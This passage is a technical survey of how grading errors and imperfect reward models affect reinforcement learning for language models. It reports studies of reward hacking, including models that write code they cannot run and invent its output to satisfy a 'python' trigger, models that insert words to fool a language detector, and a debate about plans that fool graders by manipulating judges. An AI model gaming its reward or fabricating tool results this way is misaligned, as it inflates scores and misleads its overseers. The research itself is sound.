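If the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.3, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.4 and a rejected one gets −0.6. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0 for a wrong one.

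GRPO's normalisation cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had, or use Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division.

In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This restores the average size of the gradient but enlarges its noise by the same factor, and it cannot change how the answers in a group rank. Any gain must come from larger steps and from a KL penalty that is weaker relative to the reward.

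El Mansouri and colleagues tested the correction with Dr. GRPO on school mathematics problems. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 65.9% to 70.6%, compared with 74.3% when there were no grading errors. They then used real reward models as graders and estimated the error rates from a fifth of the training problems. The correction helped Llama-3.2-1B most, raising its accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% with a grader that rejected 39% of correct answers. On programming problems, with a grader that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 points or less.

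Some of these differences may be due to chance. In one comparison, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept GRPO's usual normalisation. By their algebra, the correction should then have no effect, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%, a larger change than several of the reported gains. Gupta and Joshi add that these experiments left out GRPO's clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points without any reward correction.

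Gupta and Joshi also describe a correction that needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate this rate throughout training by having a small verifier recheck about 10% of the answers that the rule-based checker rejected. With real verifiers, this improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based checker alone. Both corrections assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, and the second failed on answer keys whose wrong answers matched the model's own mistakes.

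## Reinforcement learning with grading errors that repeat

Random grading errors mostly slow learning, because a wrong answer that earns a reward on one try usually doesn't on others. But if a verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time, training keeps rewarding that answer, and more samples don't average out the error.

Suppose a model gives answer A to a problem 20% of the time, B 30% of the time and C 50% of the time. Only A is correct, but the verifier always accepts both A and B. It therefore accepts 37.5% of wrong answers. If it accepted wrong answers at random at that rate, A would still have the highest average reward, and policy-gradient training would converge to it. But because the verifier always accepts B, A and B get the same reward, and training makes both more common and C less common.

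B gains more because each answer's average update is proportional to its current probability. If the policy has one parameter per answer, then by the time the average reward has risen from 50% to 99%, the model gives B 82% of the time and A 17%. Its true accuracy has fallen from 20% to 17%. If A had started at 30% and B at 20%, A would have ended at 82%.

In the original example, J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) starts at 0.625, so the law for random errors predicts success. The verifier stays the same, but J falls to near 0.01 because the model's answers change until almost every wrong one is B.

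### Gains from wrong keys and coin flips

Some experiments suggested that grading errors hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several faulty rewards. For one, they took the model's most common answer to each problem, kept only the problems where that answer was apparently wrong, and rewarded the model for giving it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, started at 49.4% and rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct answers. Rewarding answers by coin flip raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding any answer in the required format raised it by 13.8.

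Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with faulty rewards. Even Qwen's gains from these rewards were much smaller on competition problems written after the model's training data ended, ranging from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to reason by writing Python code, although it could not run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model start every answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

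Wrong answer keys could strengthen useful habits because many of them are close to the right answer, and because the model has to produce a complete answer to match any key. The effect of coin-flip rewards is harder to explain, because each flip is fresh noise, so the policy gradient should average zero and the model should only drift randomly.

### Clipping as a source of bias

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from coin-flip rewards to GRPO's clipping. When GRPO takes several steps on the same batch, it computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled the answer. The token's gradient becomes zero if its advantage is positive and this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, or if its advantage is negative and the ratio falls below 1 − ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.

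Suppose a token's ratio is above 1.2 and its advantage is equally likely to be positive or negative. Clipping removes the gradient that would raise the token's probability and keeps the one that would lower it, so the average gradient lowers the probability even though the reward averages zero. When the ratio is below 0.8, the average gradient raises the probability instead.

This bias favours tokens that were already likely. A token that starts with a probability of 0.05 gets the downward push once its probability passes 0.06. A token that starts at 0.9 never gets it, because a ratio of 1.2 would require a probability of 1.08, but it still gets the upward push if it falls below 0.72. Over many steps, this could strengthen behaviours learned in pretraining, such as writing code.

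When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, their main runs did not reproduce the gain within 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied widely in their results, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their experiments with similar settings, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens, and the model often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The runs that improved without clipping are stronger evidence than this ratio, because the unclipped part averages about zero when rewards are coin flips, while a small consistent bias can add up.

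Clipping makes the model's outputs less varied. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds this across many model families and attributes the gains from random rewards mainly to this loss of variety. Chen and colleagues found gains both when variety fell and when it rose, but little improvement on harder problems.

The paper's explanation is that coin flips do less damage to a model that is usually right. It defines damage as the advantage that correct answers would have received from a perfect verifier, minus the advantage they actually receive. But coin flips give correct answers an average advantage of zero however strong the model is, so this explains why a strong model has less to lose but doesn't explain why it improves.

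Another possibility is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) showed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark that was not in the model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that faulty rewards activate memorised answers, and looks for the layers responsible.

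*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorised tests cannot be the whole explanation. The study compared an OLMo model at the end of general pretraining with the same model slightly later, after some training on more task-focused text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. When the later version had written the answers, average accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the earlier version and 13.7 for the later one. When the earlier version had written them, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5 points. What a model has already learned affects how it responds to random rewards, even when the training answers are identical.

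The cause of these gains is still unsettled, but they show that test accuracy can rise even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Rising test accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a good verifier.

### Wrong keys that are really wrong

Many of the answers that Shao and colleagues used as wrong keys were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of them and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and the software had failed to recognise some equivalent expressions. Zhu and Kang then rechecked the whole set with language models, inspected samples by hand and removed 16.4% of the problems.

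Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong keys resulted in accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct keys, depending on the benchmark, and no better than rewarding the answer format alone. With one attempt per problem, the model was still more accurate than before training, but with several attempts, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before. Even making 10% of the keys wrong lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points.

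Average training reward, however, was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. Training with wrong keys therefore inflated the reported score and also led to worse performance.

Zhu and Kang got worse results when they used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as answer keys, with accuracy falling 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. This is probably because such a key rarely matches any answer, but when it matches one in a group of 16, that wrong answer gets an advantage of +3.87. This result doesn't contradict the gains from coin flips, which reward right and wrong answers equally often.

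Zhu and Kang also tested five modified versions of GRPO with 50% of the keys wrong. One was designed to correct for random grading errors, and they gave it the true error rates. All five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys, and none consistently improved on ordinary GRPO with the same wrong keys.

A correction based on average error rates can't fix a wrong answer key. On a problem with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that problem even if it is positive for the dataset as a whole. The correction doesn't change how answers rank, so the wrong answer still gets a higher reward than the correct ones.

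Ordinary human mistakes have similar effects. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected errors in 62% of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

A systematic error rewards a feature that the model can add to any answer, whereas a wrong key rewards one answer to one problem. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied systematic errors on sums of several decimal numbers. The models saw each problem only once, so memorising accepted answers could not help them. The table shows accuracy on 500 new problems after 500 training steps with different grading rules.

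| Grading rule | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accept 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Reject 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Reject answers with a certain formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accept answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
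| Accept any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. The models stopped using the rejected format and then learned to add. They also learned from a verifier that rejected every answer it classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

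False negatives do more harm when the model cannot avoid them. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no useful signal there.

Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then had the same reward, so the advantages were zero and learning stopped. Learning also plateaued under the "Certainly" rule. The models began their answers with the word and mostly continued with sound arithmetic, but improving the arithmetic would have earned them little extra reward.

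With the "python" rule, the models wrote code they could not run and made up its output. The verifier accepted these answers, so training reinforced the invented results and the models lost the ability to do the calculations. OLMo3-32B also plateaued with "Certainly" and collapsed with "python".

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only values above the correct one or only values below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the one-sided range taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

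### Why "Certainly" and "python" differ

Egashira and colleagues use the *conditional advantage* of a trigger to explain the difference. They grade a sample of answers correctly, calculate each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the trigger. For example, if 20% of all answers are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. If half the answers containing the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is +0.75. If none are correct, it is −0.5.

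They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
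| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because they spread along with correct answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were frequent and died out if they were rare. "Reason step by" was part of the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering.

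A rare trigger may never become common, because it earns no more reward than a correct answer. If the model learns to solve the problems first, the trigger no longer offers any advantage.

This also helps explain the results when the trigger worked only some of the time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward with probability 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps, but was still below normal at the end. At 50%, the models did not exploit the trigger, and training was only slightly slower than without errors.

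Suppose answers with invented code output are almost never correct. Their average reward is then equal to the probability that the trigger works, while the average reward for other answers is their true accuracy. If the trigger works 50% of the time, ordinary answers get a higher average reward once the model gets more than 50% of them right, and if it works 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 80%. If the trigger always works, ordinary answers can never get a higher average reward.

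Occasional use of a perfect verifier can have a similar effect. Using one every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing collapse required one every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger while also learning to answer correctly. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier.

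### Weak tests for computer programs

Egashira and colleagues added grading errors deliberately, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a popular set of Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs always pass them. A later project added about a hundred tests per problem.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 problems for 400 steps. The reward came from either the original tests or the added ones, with five runs for each. Zhang fixed the analysis plan before the main results existed and set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss. Zhang then tested all the models on 292 other problems, using the stronger tests.

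Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the weak tests, but performance on the other problems was only 0.20 points lower, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the drop. The true inflation is probably less than 8.37 points, because the stronger tests also rejected some correct programs. An audit of the 2,821 programs that passed only the weak tests found that about 48% were wrong.

The weak tests rewarded some wrong programs from the first steps, but the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. The model already made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and sampling 16 programs per problem at that point was enough to predict fairly well where undeserved rewards would occur.

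Training sometimes pushed the model towards wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the stronger tests, so only wrong programs got positive advantages. But the wrong programs had little in common. On the problem that produced the most, all 55 were different. A gap in one problem's tests also doesn't help the model on other problems.

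Two other models, with 1 and 1.3 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. Extending their training to 800 steps revealed no growth, but for the smaller model the experiment would probably not have detected a rise of four points.

The loss is small, but training improved performance on the other problems by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would cancel more than a third of the benefit. The loss might also be larger in other settings. The problems were short, and larger models or models trained for longer might exploit weak tests in ways that these models did not.

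### When inflation comes with lost performance

Zhang's weak tests mostly caused only inflation, while rewarding the words "Certainly" and "python" also lowered performance. One reason is that a model can add a word to any answer, but cannot easily exploit gaps in tests it never sees. Egashira and colleagues also tried a verifier that accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range. Length is harder to control than the use of a word, and in most cases this rule only delayed learning. The models exploited it more when the range was near 300 tokens, where answer length settled in ordinary training.

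A naturally occurring grading error can also give models a shortcut that works on every problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark where models should find a general rule, but the checker only tests whether they label the examples correctly. The models learned to list the labels without finding the rule. From about step 250, true performance stalled while the checker's score kept rising.

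The model also has to produce the trigger early enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote the word during training, so it learned just as well as with a perfect verifier.

Once a model uses a trigger regularly, the damage depends on whether the trigger interferes with correct work. Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward for any answer containing "python", correct or not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99% of its answers after 20 steps, and its accuracy improved because its code reasoning was usually sound. With a similar reward, Egashira and colleagues' models lost almost all their accuracy. Even a harmless trigger can stop learning once every answer earns full reward, so it does more harm when the model still has much to learn.

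## Optimising against a learned reward model

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no answer key or unit test, so developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then optimise a language model against the reward model's scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A finished reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so all its errors are persistent, and many are systematic.

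A fixed reward model allows a direct comparison between an argmax and gradient training, because both are subject to the same errors in its scores. *Best-of-n* applies an argmax by sampling n answers to a prompt from the language model and keeping the one with the highest score, without any training. In reinforcement learning, policy-gradient steps change the language model.

### A gold model in place of people

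Measuring inflation requires true scores, and human judgements of so many answers would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its *gold* score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one. They trained *proxy* reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

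They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised and the original output distribution. For best-of-n, this has an exact formula. If u is an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, best-of-n multiplies the probability density at u by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The fitted laws use the distance d = √KL, which is 2.43 in this case. For n = 60,000, KL is 10.0 and d is 3.16, so sixty times as many samples increase d by only 30%.

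The average gain in gold score followed two simple laws:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both laws, the gold score first rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning law probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

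If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 147 samples, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

One riddle from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it chose a better answer again. Results for single questions vary a lot, and the laws describe averages over many questions.

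Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely improved on chance. Using four times as many different comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not change it, because repetition adds no information about the answers the proxy scores wrongly.

### Gradient training and argmax on the same errors

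Reinforcement learning raised both scores less than best-of-n did at the same KL divergence, and reached its peak at a much higher KL. But training can also change a model in ways unrelated to reward. Suppose a model opens its answers with either of two equally good greetings, half the time each, and training happens to leave only one. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence without changing either score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing different methods.

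The proxy score is a fairer basis for comparison because both methods optimise it directly. At equal proxy scores, the two methods reached similar gold scores. Reinforcement learning had more inflation at first, but its gold score peaked higher. When errors were persistent, gradient training therefore suffered about as much inflation as choosing the highest-scoring sample, even though it did not explicitly select from a set of samples.

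Gradient training can also move a policy much further than best-of-n sampling. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it only widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

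Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while policy gradients also depend on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy-gradient training is slow if the reward model gives similar scores to all the answers the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller means at least ten times as much training.

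Over a limited training run, training on a less accurate proxy with larger gaps can therefore improve performance more than training on the true reward. Razin and colleagues observed this in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

### Why independent normal errors cannot cause the fall

The shrinkage formula from the first section implies that independent normal errors slow the rise in true reward but never reverse it, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause. For example, if the true reward and the error both have variance 1, the true reward of the chosen answer averages 1.09 for best-of-10 and 2.29 for best-of-1,000, compared with 1.54 and 3.24 without errors.

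They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the usual range, so the proxy learns to reward length, but beyond some point extra length makes answers worse.

A small calculation shows how this makes true reward rise and then fall. Suppose an answer's length x, measured in standard deviations from the average, is normally distributed. The proxy score is x and the true reward is x − x²/4, so the proxy is nearly right for typical answers and increasingly wrong for very long ones. True reward averages −0.25 for a single answer, 0.86 for best-of-10, 0.89 for best-of-100 and 0.58 for best-of-1,000. The best-of-n law may have its shape for the same reason. If the proxy score rises in proportion to d and the shortfall grows with the square of the proxy score, the true gain has the form d(α − βd).

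### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also cause a fall in true reward if extreme errors are common enough. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average measured reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model. Its true reward may be no higher than the starting model's.

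The proof uses a policy that nearly always behaves like the starting model but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous error. To raise average measured reward by at least 10, the policy can give answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, or answers with errors above 1,000,000 in 0.001% of cases. If the starting model's chance of an error above t is 1/t², the first option has a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats and the second only 0.00015. If that chance is e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, both options have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

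A KL penalty therefore can't rule out this failure when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit when true reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit. They find the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for a rule that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, the average true reward falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises, so picking the highest-scoring of many samples is vulnerable too.

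These theorems show which policies exist, but they don't show which ones training will find. Policy gradients reinforce only answers that the model samples, so training may never discover an answer with a probability of one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues also say that the outcome depends on training dynamics. A bounded reward would rule out unlimited inflation, but it is unsuitable for some tasks. For a stock-trading system, for example, a capped reward would penalise all losses beyond a certain size equally.

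Current reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normal, as were the smaller model's scores on random tokens. The result for the larger model on random tokens was less clear. The researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. A policy that 1% of the time produced the best sequence they found would move more than 13 nats from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

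Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a reward model's errors probably depend on the same features of an answer as its quality does. Light tails alone don't guarantee that more optimisation is safe. In the length example, every score was normally distributed, and true reward still fell.

### How far the data allow one to go

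Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Their model has a large set of possible answers whose true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy starts without any information about rewards and then learns from the comparisons. They prove that its gain is at most σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}), in two steps:

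1. A policy that has moved K nats from a start that ignores rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), which has the same form as the information bound in the section on repeated passes.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy knows nothing about the rest. It can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. On average about 2pM of them are relevant, and the highest of that many normal variables exceeds their mean by at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)).

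Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this limit. They compare every pair within a set of about √(2M) answers, which ranks the whole set, and the policy chooses the highest-ranked answer relevant to the prompt. Using √M answers instead of M only halves the logarithm, so for large datasets and budgets the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels contain random errors.

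More data raises the limit very slowly. With σ = 1 and p = 1, the limit is 3.8 for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by 37%.

The experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Each proxy learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score across all n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

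However, log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √log M when the smallest proxy was trained on noisy labels. For the larger proxies trained on clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better. The experiment is stronger evidence for slow, logarithmic growth than for the exact formula.

The peaks grew in the same way when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with *tilting*, which reweights sampled answers by the exponential of their proxy score. Tilting gives the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would produce if it optimised perfectly. They did not train a policy, so the experiment doesn't show that gradient training follows the law.

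The law suggests stopping at a KL budget that grows as ln(pM). Doubling the data then raises the budget by only 0.69 nats, which allows about twice as many samples in best-of-n. Developers still need some trustworthy scores to find the peak, because p is unknown in practice and the theory determines the budget only up to constants.

In the theory, optimising past this budget is wasteful but harmless. The proxy in the proof scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, as in the Bayesian remedy from the first section, so its scores are right on average even after optimisation. Real reward models don't meet this condition, so optimising past the budget can lower the gold score.

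### Searching over plans and training a policy

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the severity of the curse depends on how an AI system uses its grader. One possible design searches all plans for the one the grader rates highest. The number of plans grows exponentially with their length, and some will probably fool any grader people can build, for instance by manipulating the person who judges them. This search chooses such a plan whenever its mistaken score is higher than the best accurate one.

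Turner does not object to using a grader's scores to train a policy. A parent's praise may lead a child to value hard work rather than praise, and the child would then have no reason to try to fool the parent. Similarly, a trained policy may learn to do good work without searching for the grader's errors. Turner adds that people usually consider only a few plans and make small errors in judging them, and that a sensible agent would avoid planning methods that tend to produce misleading plans.

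Critics replied that a system choosing among fewer plans still picks the one with the highest estimate. They argued that people consider few plans and still fall for scams and false ideologies, and that a highly capable AI system might have to search as much as a whole society does. Others argued that systems that search for high-scoring plans may be more capable, so someone will build them and researchers will have to make them safe. Turner answered that a full argmax wastes effort because the system must protect its grader against the plans it generates.

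The experiments in the previous section also limit the argument, because policy-gradient training taught models to write "python" when the verifier rewarded the word, without any search over plans. Training may not find every error in the reward, but it reinforces outputs that exploit an error if the policy already produces them often enough.

Another objection concerns the distinction between search and training, since reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also solves a maximisation problem. If the penalty has weight β, the known optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a related result that best-of-n and KL-constrained reinforcement learning become equivalent in a certain limit. But this maximisation is over probability distributions rather than single answers, which can matter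 a great deal. Sampling an essay from a language model usually gives readable text, while the single most probable essay may repeat one word hundreds of times.

Reinforcement learning can do worse than filtering, which keeps only samples with high scores. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one bad sentence that the grader mistakenly scores at 100,000. Keeping only sentences with scores above 99 returns the bad one about one time in 10,000. At the optimum of KL-penalised training with penalty weight β = 7,200, the bad sentence makes up about half of all outputs, while the average reward of the ordinary sentences has risen by only about 0.1. No value of β gives much improvement without making the bad sentence common. An actual training run might avoid this problem by never sampling the bad sentence.

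A toy example from the same debate needs no extreme error. A model combines three components, and only persuasiveness is measured:

- A makes answers both true and persuasive.
- B makes them true but has no effect on persuasiveness.
- C makes them persuasive but has no effect on truth.

Each component's contribution varies randomly from answer to answer, and the three weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights start equal, the contributions have standard deviation 1, and their averages are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C. The truth score starts at 0.67 and persuasiveness at 0.73. Best-of-4 raises persuasiveness to about 1.2 and truth to 0.91, because a persuasive answer often has a large contribution from A. If reinforcement learning adjusts the weights instead, it moves all the weight to C, which also raises persuasiveness to 1.2 but reduces truth to zero.

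The result depends on small differences. If C's average were 0.8, reinforcement learning would move all the weight to A and end with a truth score of 1. The example also assumes that training can change only the three weights, but real networks are far more flexible. Its author doubted that it explains much of what happens in practice, because best-of-n also overoptimises real reward models. Gao and colleagues' experiment supports this doubt, since reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n.

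### Ensembles

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. If the errors of five models have a correlation of 0.5, their average score still has 60% of a single model's error variance.

More cautious rules lower the score when the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common ones from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the rewards worse but pays a cost of β for each nat of change in their distribution. The resulting score is

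−β ln(average of exp(−rᵢ/β)),

where rᵢ is the score from model i. With a very large β, this is the mean of the scores, and with a β near zero it is the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. The formula gives 0.18 at β = 1 and −0.68 at β = 0.2. The version that subtracts the variance gives 0.24 at β = 1 and −1.18 at β = 0.2. A value of −1.18 is lower than any model's score, so this version can be too pessimistic when the scores fall into two separate groups.

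As with the paired critics in actor-critic methods, none of these rules helps when all the models make the same mistake. Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues, whose own paper is purely theoretical, cite evidence that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean if the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar. Ensembles also often take more compute to train and run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes in a review of these methods.

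### Penalties for unusual answers

Another method uses less compute because it needs only one reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its prediction error tends to be larger for answers unlike those in its training data, so they subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward before choosing the best of n answers. The table shows the accuracy of answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the second network only on answers to problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset.

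| Score used to choose | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, n = 512 | BigBench-Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty recovered most of the accuracy that the reward model lost at large n. On the other two tests, choosing the least unusual answer worked better without the reward model than with it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from ignoring a poor reward model rather than correcting it.

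Accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. In a separate comparison on GSM8K at n = 512, accuracy was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The method also can't detect errors on ordinary answers, so a reward model that slightly overrates long answers within the usual range will still do so.

### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. People can mark down answers that exploited the reward model's errors, so those errors don't persist into the next round.

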